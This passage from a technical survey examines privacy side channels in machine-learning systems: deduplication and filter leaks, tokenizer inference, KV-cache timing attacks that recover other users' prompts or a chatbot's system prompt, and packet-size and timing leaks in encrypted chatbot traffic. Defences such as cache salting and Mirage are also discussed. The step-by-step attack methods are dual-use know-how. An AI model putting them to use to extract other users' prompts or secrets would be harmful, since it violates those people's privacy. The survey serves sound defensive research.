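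This attack looks for an odd mistake that a model would make only if it had memorised that mistake, whereas an ordinary membership attack has to detect the slight effect of a correctly labelled picture on the model.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack on 250 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It reached a true positive rate of 98.0 percent at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. An ordinary attack on the same deduplicated data reached 2.7 percent. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack reached 6.3 percent, even with eight mislabelled copies per target. The attacker must get a picture into the training data, which is easiest when the developer collects it from the internet.

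If the filter keeps one copy, that copy may be the attacker's, and the true positive rate falls to 40.9 percent. But if the filter also removes near-duplicates, the attacker can plant eight altered versions of the photograph. The filter in the experiment summarised each image as a list of numbers and treated two images as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9. Each planted version had a similarity of about 0.9 to the target but about 0.81 to the other versions. If the target is absent, the filter keeps all eight. If it is present, the filter groups the versions together because each is similar to the target, and removes nearly all of them. This raised the true positive rate to 90.4 percent.

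Defences against data poisoning can leak in the same way. In federated learning, the FoolsGold defence reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, since they may be one attacker under several names. An attacker can join with photographs of the person who appears in the target's data and see whether the model learns from them. If it doesn't, the target is probably taking part. This inference was right 85 percent of the time in a small experiment with five ordinary participants, compared with 67.5 percent for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence.

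### How deduplication undoes a privacy proof

Earlier researchers had suggested combining deduplication with DP-SGD for extra protection. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the combination by planting 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image. They compared two datasets, one with the original image and one without. After deduplication, the two datasets given to DP-SGD differed in 256 examples.

| ε according to the DP-SGD analysis | Measured lower bound on ε for the whole system |
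|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

At ε = 1, ignoring δ, the theorem guarantees that one training example makes any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. For a group of 256 examples, the bound weakens to ε = 256, which offers no practical protection. The measured ε of 7.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1,800, which is far above the limit for one example but well within the limit for 256, so the experiment does not contradict the theorem. However, the theorem covers only the filtered dataset, and the people whose pictures the operator collected need a guarantee about the dataset before filtering.

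The exact lower bounds deserve some caution because they must depend on statistical assumptions about how the models' answers vary. The experiment used 128 models for each setting, too few to establish a value as high as 7.5 just by counting right and wrong guesses. The change from one example to 256 does not depend on these assumptions.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Without it, models memorise far more, and DP-SGD protects a record less with every extra copy. Their attack requires someone to plant data, whereas repeated records leak even if nobody does.

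A repaired guarantee has to include the filter's own effect. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate it from how many other records one person's data can alter during preprocessing, and by how much. Replacing missing values with the average, for instance, alters many records slightly. For a result protected by Laplace noise, their bound rises from ε to

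ε · (1 + 2p / (n − p)),

where n is the number of records and p is the number with missing values. With 10,000 records and 500 missing values, this is an increase of about 10.5 percent. Deduplication costs more because it removes whole records. The corresponding bound is ε(1 + p), where p is now twice the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates. If no cluster has more than three members, the guarantee weakens from ε to 7ε.

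These bounds hold only for datasets without very large clusters or too many missing values. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on a hub-and-spokes dataset their method does no better than multiplying ε by the number of records. To extend the guarantee to every dataset, they propose a private check before release. The program calculates how many records would have to change before the dataset became problematic, adds noise to that number, and gives no answer if the result is too low. They worked out the details for principal component analysis, which compresses data to its main directions of variation, but not for deduplication.

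### Private data that only guides the selection

Some developers try to protect private data by never training on it. A hospital might use its scans only to pick similar images from a public collection, then train on those images. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can still reveal whose scans were used.

One common method for selecting public images gives each one a score equal to its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker who sees the scores and has a list of candidate private images can look for the candidate whose similarity matches each score. The attacker can also rule out any candidate whose similarity exceeds the score, because its presence would have raised the score. Seeing only which public images the developer selected is often enough to identify private images, although a private image that was never the closest match affects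 neither the scores nor the selection.

Attacking the finished model is harder. The attacker has to plant public images that the developer will select only if a particular private image is present. The planted images carry odd captions, such as "ratatouille" on a picture of something else, and the attacker checks whether the model learned the odd association. With 100 private satellite images, this attack identified up to 21.4 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. To avoid training a large model for every test, Wahdany and colleagues recorded only whether the developer's selection included the planted images. They had checked separately that five such images left a detectable trace in a model trained on a million images.

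Adding differentially private noise to the selection cut the true positive rate in a test with 1,000 private images from 98.4 percent to 5.4 percent at ε = 100 and to 1.1 percent at ε = 10, with 1 percent false positives. An ε of 10 formally allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000, so the noise stopped these attacks but guarantees little protection against better ones. Removing the most exposed private images did not work, because others became exposed in their place.

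Developers also collect records that they then leave out of training. *Data Lineage Inference* (2024) drew attention to the privacy of these records, which can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the collection took an HIV test. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that distinguishes collected images from outside ones with an AUC of 0.82 when the developer keeps 40 percent of the collection, compared with 0.55 for a standard attack. But this version of the attack re-runs the developer's selection method on overlapping samples of data and does not use the model's answers. It can work only if the collected images differ from the outside ones or the attacker already knows much of the collection. The result is therefore weak evidence that a deployed model leaks this information.

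### What a tokenizer's vocabulary reveals

Language model tokenizers are usually built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Strings that are common in the tokenizer's training data therefore get their own tokens. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes Reddit usernames such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". A tokenizer built from medical records could contain more sensitive strings.

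Keeping the vocabulary secret may not help. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered it by exploiting the limit on how much text a model can read at once. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens and an attacker wants to know whether a certain string is a single token. The attacker writes that the user's favourite colour is red, repeats the string 768 times, and then asks for the colour. If the string is one token, the repetitions take up 768 tokens and the first sentence still fits. If it is two, they take up 1,536 tokens, the first sentence is cut off, and the model can only guess the colour.

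Longer tokens consist of shorter ones, so the attacker can reconstruct the whole vocabulary, starting from single bytes. For GPT-2 this took about 820 million queries, which would be impractical against most paid services. Finding out how the model splits a particular text took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check bills based on token counts. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the published vocabulary to infer whether a whole dataset, such as the text of one website, was used to build the tokenizer. The attacker trains many tokenizers, some with the dataset and some without, and checks which group's unusual tokens better match the published ones. Against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771. It was more successful with larger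 vocabularies and larger target datasets.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens carry most of the information. If a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, a common word will pass that threshold whether or not the tokenizer's training data includes a particular website. But a username that appears 950 times elsewhere and 80 times on that website will pass only if the website is included. Their attack achieved a higher AUC than Tong and colleagues' best method while training 8 to 20 tokenizers instead of 96, though its results at low false positive rates were mixed.

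They also tested defences against an attacker who knew about them. Randomising the order of merges did little, since the information lies in which tokens exist. Removing rare tokens helped more, but the affected text then split into unusually small pieces, which the attacker could detect. At the vocabulary sizes that companies use, no defence reduced the attack's accuracy to that of random guessing. VaultGemma's guarantee excludes its tokenizer, and these results suggest that the exclusion has some practical importance. However, the attacks identify whole datasets, not the single sequences that the guarantee protects.

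### Filters that block memorised text

A filter against memorised text checks each new token before the user sees it. If the token would complete a sequence of, for example, 20 tokens that appears in the training data, the filter substitutes the most likely token that would not. If the filter is exact, any 20-token sequence in the system's output is therefore proven to be absent from the training data.

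Testing for membership takes more work, because a model may fail to produce a passage when another continuation is more likely, even if the filter doesn't block it. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can compare the answers with and without it. Otherwise, the attacker can repeat the whole passage several times in the prompt and then give only its beginning. A capable model will almost always continue the pattern, so if the rest of the passage doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it.

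Training the model with DP-SGD does not prevent this, because the filter uses the original data. Adding a single record can change the filter's decision from "allow" to "block" with certainty, which violates the definition of differential privacy in the same way as the clinic's timed query.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the method on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, using changes that programmers had made to tqdm, a popular software project. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce every tested change made after October 2021, but only some of the earlier ones. They inferred that collection of its training data ended that month, which matched the cutoff of OpenAI's models at the time. The filter appeared to block approximate matches too, so some individual results were wrong.

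A match in the same test would now show that the code is in a public index, not that Copilot trained on it. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter that checks suggestions and about 150 characters of surrounding code against an index of public code on its site. According to GitHub's *code referencing* documentation, the index excludes private repositories. Restricting a filter to public material is also a possible fix, because such a filter cannot reveal private training data.

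A filter built from private data could leak much more than membership. In a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list of forbidden text. The attacker started with the standard first line of a key file, tested every possible next token, kept those that the filter seemed to block, and repeated this for the tokens that followed. If a choice led to a dead end, the attacker went back and tried another. This recovered about 90 percent of the keys, with an average of around 340,000 queries. The models had never trained on the keys, so the attacker learned them from the filter alone.

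Delays can also reveal a filter. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) found signs that OpenAI was blocking certain newspaper articles, and that responses took longer when the filter acted. A user could test for the filter just by asking the model to repeat an article. But the filter seemed to cover only articles that OpenAI thought its models were likely to reproduce, so an unblocked article could still have been in the training data.

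### Filters that compare users' queries

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier often sends it thousands of slight variations of one picture. A defence called Blacklight stores a fingerprint of each query and rejects any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. It compares queries from all users, since an attacker could otherwise spread the attack over several accounts.

If a filter rejects images that closely match earlier queries, anyone can find out whether somebody else has submitted a particular picture by submitting it again. Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to a protected classifier, then tested those images and 1,000 others. The filter's rejections identified all 1,000 earlier queries with no false positives. The attacker needs the picture or a near copy, but that could be enough to check whether a patient had submitted a known scan. A fixed model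 on its own keeps no record of past queries, so a guarantee about its training data does not cover what the filter reveals about them.

Comparing queries only within each account would remove the leak, but an attacker with several accounts could then get past the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest allowing a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they did not test this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defence that flags accounts sending many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. Since it judges each account by its own queries, it should not reveal other people's queries, but an attacker could still get past it by using several accounts.

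Some tools for detecting AI-written text also leak information about users. They store everything a language model has written and search it for a match. If an essay matches, the person checking it learns that the model wrote something similar for another user.

### Choosing the training settings

Before training, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update or the clipping limit in DP-SGD. Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the best. The choice then depends on the private data, even if the final training run is differentially private.

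Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give an example with a simple classifier trained on 40 points, where one setting controls how heavily it penalises mistakes. Increasing this setting made accuracy worse, but when eight outliers were added to the data, accuracy was highest at a setting of around 8. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were present. Papernot and Steinke constructed the example to show this leak, and eight outliers among 48 points are unusually influential, so it does not show how much a typical choice reveals.

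When a developer trains several models with differential privacy and publishes the best, accounting for only one run can understate the privacy loss. Suppose a run produces a bad model with probability q on one dataset and e^ε · q on its neighbour, the largest ratio that pure differential privacy allows. If the developer trains m models, the published one is bad only if all m are bad. This happens with probability q^m on the first dataset and e^(mε) · q^m on the second, so the ratio grows from e^ε to e^(mε). With ε = 1, the ratio is about 2.7 for one run and 22,000 for ten.

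The solution is to choose the number of runs at random and keep it secret. A bad model may then mean only that there was one run, which reveals much less. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that drawing the number from a geometric distribution gives a total of 3ε, however many runs the developer makes on average. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a distribution that favours small numbers more strongly. However, the search may stop after one or two attempts and miss a good setting. The proof also assumes that the developer picks each setting at random, without using the results of earlier runs.

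Later work has refined these results. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructed a case where the general bound is almost exact, but proved a better bound for DP-SGD. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) developed a private search that chooses each new setting using the results of earlier ones. Under certain conditions, the search converges near a local optimum, with an error that depends on the privacy level.

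Papernot and Steinke suggest that developers who find the added privacy loss from the search too high should state two guarantees, one for the final training run and one that includes the search. Even the second would miss some effects of tuning. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that the usual ways of improving accuracy at a fixed ε, such as larger batches, higher learning rates and more training steps, also made models leak more in practical tests. It recommends limiting both ε and measured leakage where the risks are well understood, and tuning only within those limits.

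## Shared caches that reveal other users' prompts

Attackers learned from Blacklight's rejections that somebody else had submitted a picture. A shared KV cache leaks the same kind of information about text through response times, because a server answers sooner if another customer has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Customers can therefore test guesses about each other's prompts if the provider's privacy promise leaves out response times, even when access controls stop them from reading those prompts directly.

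### Why a matching opening is faster

Different customers' prompts can share a KV cache because the stored results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts therefore have identical results up to the first token that differs. The cache cannot reuse results for a passage they share after that point.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time caching saves for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 processor. Computing the results for one token takes about 14 billion operations, or 0.045 milliseconds at 312 trillion operations a second. Loading stored results means reading about half a megabyte, which takes 0.00035 milliseconds.

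The time saved on one token is tiny, but over a long prompt it can add up to the hundreds of milliseconds that Shewale and colleagues measured. Someone who wants to know whether a rival has been analysing a certain contract could send the contract's opening pages to the same service. A fast answer would suggest that another customer had sent those pages recently.

### Guessing one piece at a time

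An attacker who does not know the text can guess it one token at a time, because the cache also speeds up partial matches. The attacker tries every candidate for the first token, keeps the one that gets a faster answer, and moves on to the second. For a text of L tokens with V candidates for each, this takes at most L × V attempts, while guessing the whole text at once could take V^L.

Guessing an eight-digit account number all at once could take 100 million attempts. If each digit is a token, guessing digit by digit takes at most 8 × 10 = 80. Some servers reuse stored results only in blocks of B tokens, which raises the maximum to (L/B) × V^B for a secret of L tokens with V possible values each. With blocks of four, the attacker has to get four digits right at once and may need 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 attempts.

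Real attacks are harder. Ordinary text has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, so attackers use their own language model to propose likely continuations. Timings are noisy, so attackers may need to repeat a measurement, but the server also caches their guesses, and a wrong guess gets a fast answer the second time. Clearing the cache fixes this but also removes the victim's text.

### Attacks on test servers

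Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided precise timing by using the order in which answers return. SGLang, an open-source serving program, can give priority to waiting requests that share the longest opening with cached text. Their attack, PromptPeek, recovers one token at a time:

1. Send a batch of identical filler requests, made of the text recovered so far plus a very unlikely token. These keep the server busy and put the filler text in the cache.
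2. Queue up several candidates for the next token, followed by more filler.
3. Watch the order of the answers. A candidate that matches the victim's text ties with the filler for length and keeps its place ahead of the second batch. The wrong candidates match one token less and come last.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on one A100. They report an average success rate of 95 percent when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the prompts, but this includes partial recoveries. The attack recovered 90 percent of short instructions in full, 78 percent of role-playing prompts and only 31 percent of fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace. On average, each token took between 126 and 212 guesses, not counting the filler.

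PromptPeek worked much better when the attacker knew the template. It then recovered all the user's entries in 170 of the 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts. In one case, it took 60 guesses to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. These guess counts come from a server with a single victim. In a separate test, the attack recovered shorter stretches of text once there were more than 200 simulated users, because their requests pushed the victim's text out of memory sooner.

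Song and colleagues used the time to first token to target a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer places before every user's message. The attacker chats with the bot, which puts the system prompt in the cache, then sends a guess directly to the underlying server and times the answer. Sending 15 unrelated requests clears the cache for the next attempt. This works because the attacker can put the system prompt back by using the chatbot again, but they would have no way to restore another user's one-off question.

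With ten timings per guess, the attack detected a matching token with a true positive rate of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. The full attack, run over a local network, recovered tokens with 89 percent accuracy and needed about 111 queries per token. But it rarely got far into a prompt. Among 200 targets, the most successful half yielded an average of 11.6 tokens, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens. The main limit was how well the attacker could guess the next token.

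In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked medical question-answering systems that insert the user's words into a fixed template. They recovered the exact disease in 62 percent of cases but the exact description of symptoms in only 13.5 percent. Disease names come from a fairly short list, whereas people can describe symptoms in many different ways.

Both groups also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse one when a new question is close enough in meaning. A match takes milliseconds instead of seconds, so it is much easier to detect. Zheng and colleagues recovered the meaning of 43 to 100 percent of legal questions, depending on the area of law. Song and colleagues tested whether a named person had asked about a particular illness. With five probes, they detected 95.4 percent of such questions. They also wrongly flagged 15.2 percent of questions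 about the same person and a different illness, so a match is weaker evidence about the diagnosis than the detection rate alone suggests.

### Auditing commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether 17 commercial providers shared caches between customers. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" account:

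1. The victim sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider spreads requests over several servers.
2. The attacker sends a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and records the time to first token.
3. For comparison, someone sends a completely new random prompt and records the time.
4. Repeat until there are 250 timings of each kind.

If the provider does not share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap

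D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of timings no longer than t. They reported caching only if a gap that large had a probability below 10⁻⁸ without it, and used an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests. Random letters ruled out accidental matches, since two such prompts share their first 15 tokens with a probability below 10⁻²⁵.

They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one service.

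| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Llama 3 or 3.1 at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; the text-embedding-3-small model at OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
| Within one organisation | Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic; GPT-4o mini at OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that they shared caches within an organisation, so the sharing broke no promise, but colleagues could still test guesses about one another's prompts. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared. The table therefore shows how the services worked in 2024 and may not reflect current practice.

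A negative result from a timing audit does not prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek reported how many tokens of each request came from its cache, but the audit found no difference in its response times. The reported counts also confirmed that DeepSeek kept different users' caches separate.

Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker could confirm that somebody had sent a commercial service a long text the attacker already knew. They could not extract unknown prompts from these services. They could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and their probes contaminated later measurements. They considered the extraction attacks by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, but thought templates with a few private fields might be easier targets.

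The timings also suggested that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, was a decoder-only Transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The cache hits pointed to this architecture because a server can reuse its results for the opening of a prompt with a new ending only if the results for each token do not depend on later tokens. Separate caches for each user would not have hidden the architecture, because one account is enough to run the test.

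### When many customers share one account

A provider can isolate its accounts and still leave an app's customers exposed to each other, because apps commonly send every user's data through one developer account. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that worked this way, using DeepSeek. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to identify which ones another user had uploaded. Treating any answer within two seconds as a match gave an average accuracy of 89 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent.

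*KeyPooling* (2026) studies the same problem in relays, companies that forward their customers' requests to model providers and pay the bill. If the provider sees only the relay's identity, it cannot tell the relay's customers apart in its cache. A provider that promises to isolate "users" therefore needs to specify whether users are the people typing the prompts or the accounts billed for them.

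### Separate caches and salts

Giving each customer a separate cache removes this leak at its source. Providers do not need separate hardware. vLLM labels each block of cached text with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous label. Adding a secret value, or salt, to the first label separates one customer's cache from another's:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0), and h_j = H(h_{j−1}, block j) for every later block.

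Each label depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every label. Two customers with different salts therefore get no matches from each other, even if they send identical text. Semantic caches match prompts by similar meaning instead of equal labels, so they need a separate store for each customer.

The slowdown from separating users' caches depends on what customers send. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send the same long opening. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the amount of reusable material varied widely between collections of prompts. In one collection, 31.5 percent of the material was reusable within a user's own requests and 9.5 percent between users. In another, none was reusable within a user's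 own requests and 63.1 percent was reusable between users. In the paper's tests, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model.

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes adding the salt where the private part of a prompt begins, so that customers can still share cached public instructions. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 92.8 percent of the time saved by full sharing. Addagada extrapolated this estimate from measured delays and tested the wider defence only in simulation. The method requires someone to identify correctly where the private part starts.

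### Larger blocks, selective sharing and delays

Sharing only larger blocks makes prompts harder to guess while still allowing reuse between customers. When Song and colleagues raised the minimum block size from one token to four, their attack recovered 49 percent of tokens instead of 91.5 percent and needed roughly twice as many queries per token. With vLLM's default of 16 tokens, an attacker would have to search about 10⁸³ possibilities to guess a block of unknown text.

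Addagada points out that this offers little protection for prompts built from templates. If a prompt reads "Show transactions for account" followed by a number, the attacker already knows everything except the number. Checking whether a given account number is in the cache takes one request, whatever the block size.

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to share only text that looks harmless. It treats every new block as private until a series of checks clears it, starting with simple rules for items such as phone numbers and ending with a large model for doubtful cases. It also makes a block private again if the pattern of requests looks like probing. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolated caches. But the protection depends on recognising private text, and a harmless-looking sentence can be sensitive because of who sent it.

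A provider could also delay every cached answer until it looks uncached. Users would lose the faster responses, but the provider would still save computing power. As with Kocher's attack, repeated measurements can overcome small random delays. Chu and colleagues argue that cached answers must therefore take almost as long as the slowest uncached ones, which would cancel most of the time saved. Without such delays, caching can cut the time to first token by as much as 73 percent.

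### Delaying answers only after repeated guesses

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) presents a defence that lets all customers keep using the same cache at full speed. A gateway delays finished answers only after a customer starts behaving like an attacker.

The gateway counts how many different continuations a customer has tried after a sensitive opening, such as the instructions of a medical chatbot. Each new continuation adds 1 to a score that otherwise falls by 0.5 percent a second, while exact repeats add nothing. By default, the first continuation gets a normal answer, but a second one soon afterwards pushes the score above 1, which triggers the delays.

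The reason for counting continuations is that an attacker needs many probes to find an unpredictable secret. Yan and Zhang derive a minimum from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the secret has M possible values and H bits of uncertainty, and each probe reveals at most C bits. To be wrong with probability at most ε, the attacker needs at least

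k ≥ (H − h(ε) − ε · log₂(M − 1)) / C

probes, where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. A secret with a million equally likely values has about 20 bits. If each probe reveals at most one bit, finding it with certainty takes at least 20 probes. Guessing the values one by one would take far more, since most probes would rule out only one of them.

Once the delays begin, the gateway picks a target time τ near the slow end of recent uncached requests. If the first token is ready after t, the gateway delays it by

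Δ = max(0, τ − t)

and delays every later token by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the later ones would pile up and arrive in a burst that revealed the delay. When several probes arrive together, the gateway also releases the answers in random order, which blocks attacks like PromptPeek.

In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rate of Song and colleagues' attack from 92.4 to 0.2 percent and that of InputSnatch from 59.4 to 0.4 percent. The success rate of a newer attack based on the order of answers fell from 68.8 percent to zero.

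Yan and Zhang also compared the time to first token with that under isolation, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 customers whose prompts began with the same sensitive text. The table gives the times in milliseconds.

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |
| SafeKV | 88 | 1,777 |

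At the lower load, isolation adds almost no delay, but near the server's capacity it creates a long queue because the server must process the same opening again for every customer. The advantage of Mirage therefore depends on how busy the server is and how much text its customers share.

### How much the proof guarantees

Delayed answers still leak a little. The proof limits the information in each to δ bits, where δ is the largest advantage that any test could have in distinguishing cached answers from uncached ones. With N₁ undelayed probes, each revealing at most one bit, and a negligible chance of error, the minimum becomes

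k ≥ N₁ + (H − N₁) / δ.

Yan and Zhang estimate δ at 0.06 from a classifier with an AUC of 0.53. With one undelayed probe, finding the secret with a million possible values would then take at least 317 probes. But the best test they tried gives only a lower limit for δ, and stronger tests on the 14-billion-parameter model had AUCs of up to 0.63. By the same rough conversion, an AUC of 0.63 gives a δ of 0.26 and a minimum of 74 probes. A real attack might need many more, but the proof does not guarantee that.

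One measurement is also hard to explain. Delaying every token equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged, yet a classifier that used only those gaps had an AUC of 0.90 without the defence and 0.53 with it. Yan and Zhang attribute the drop to the way Mirage matches delays to the current load, but this matching affects when the answer starts, not the gaps. The proof assumes that the gaps reveal nothing once the first delay is known, so this assumption needs a better test.

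The paper is unusually clear about its scope. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can time every token of their own answers, and the secret is the text that follows a known opening. The claim excludes:

- information from the early probes, before the delays begin;
- the number of tokens in an answer and patterns in encrypted network traffic;
- hardware channels, such as processor caches;
- attackers with privileged access to the server, and leaks through the model's answers or the stored results themselves.

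The gateway must also recognise which openings are sensitive and count all of an attacker's guesses under the same opening. A provider can treat every request to a private service as sensitive instead of relying on a list of suspicious words.

Excluding early probes matters most for secrets that are easy to guess. One undelayed probe reveals little about an unknown paragraph, but it is enough for Addagada's test of whether a particular account number is in the cache. Yan and Zhang offer a stricter setting that delays the first request too, but this also slows down honest first-time users. Mirage also keeps a separate score for each verified user, so someone with several verified accounts would get an undelayed probe on each. A single score for everyone would prevent this, but in a stress test it delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests.

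A patient attacker could wait for the score to fall between guesses. In an idealised test that reset the score before every guess and kept the victim's text in the cache throughout, this strategy succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for guessing. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because a busy server would discard the text during the wait. But cache lifetimes vary. Zheng and colleagues listed 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI in 2024 and hours to days for DeepSeek. A provider with long-lived caches would need a score that falls much more slowly, which would also prolong the delays for legitimate users who triggered them.

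## What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

An eavesdropper on a user's connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can learn about a conversation even if the chatbot's provider shares no caches between customers. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, hides the contents of chatbot traffic, but the eavesdropper can still count the packets, measure their sizes and record when each one arrives.

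McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that modern TLS encryption preserves length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C,

where C is a small constant. This does not contradict the security proof, which compares only texts of equal length. Because chatbots stream their answers, an eavesdropper can collect hundreds of lengths and delays from a single answer, and both can depend on its words.

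### Reading token lengths from packets

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a model answers a question about Portugal. The first packet is 95 bytes long and contains the token "Port", and the second is 93 bytes long and contains "ug". An eavesdropper can subtract the 91 bytes of fixed packaging from each to get the token lengths, 4 and 2. Some services send the whole answer so far in every message, so the eavesdropper subtracts the size of the previous message instead.

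Many different texts can have the same sequence of token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence saying that a woman has two things, one with a four-letter name and one with a five-letter name. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so nearly 800,000 sentences are possible. To narrow the choice, they trained one language model to guess the opening sentence from token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence using the previous guess as context. They also trained the models on sample answers from the target chatbot, because chatbots have a recognisable style and repeat stock phrases.

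Weiss and colleagues demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It accurately reconstructed 29 percent of answers and identified the topic of 55 percent. Cloudflare reproduced their examples but found that accuracy varied enormously when it tried other answers and models. An eavesdropper also has no way to tell accurate reconstructions from fluent but wrong ones.

Cloudflare responded by adding a field called "p" to every message and filling it with a random number of characters. The eavesdropper can no longer find a token's length by subtracting a constant, but the padding does not change the number of messages or when they arrive.

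### Why some words arrive faster

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, which works as follows:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which is much quicker than generating the same tokens one by one.
3. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, and drafting starts again from there.

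Text therefore arrives in bursts when it is predictable and slowly when it is surprising. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) gives the example that what follows "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than what follows "log(53.5) =". Several other speed-ups, such as letting the model skip some of its layers for easy tokens, have the same weakness.

To tell which of two prompts a victim had sent, Carlini and Nasr sent each prompt to the service about 100 times and recorded the gaps between packets. They then checked which set of recordings the victim's traffic resembled more. On open-source systems this worked nearly every time, and they could also identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90 percent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's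 language. Because the attack uses only delays, it still worked after the services had hidden their token lengths.

Delays are noisy on a busy network, but speculative decoding also affects packet sizes. If a server sends all the tokens from one step together, a successful draft makes a larger packet. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) simulated a medical chatbot that users could ask any of 50 known questions. The eavesdropper recorded up to 30 answers to each question in advance and trained a classifier on their packet sizes. With a server more than 1,500 miles away, the classifier identified 77.6 percent of questions, compared with 14.4 percent for a classifier that used delays and 2 percent for guessing.

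That result required the model to answer in much the same way each time. When a setting made answers more varied, accuracy fell to 24 percent. Accuracy also depended on knowing the exact questions. In tests of three other forms of speculative decoding, it was at most 40 percent when users rephrased them. Even so, hiding the length of each token is not enough. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, packet sizes still revealed how many tokens each step had produced, and accuracy stayed above 50 percent.

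One of these systems, REST, takes its drafts from a store of existing text instead of from a small model. If several tokens arrive together, the user learns that the phrase is in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by asking the model to continue phrases that had already leaked. Using only public material removes this risk, as it does with filters for memorised text.

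The total number of tokens can also be revealing. Without speculative decoding, the time for an answer of n tokens is roughly

T ≈ TTFT + (n − 1) · t,

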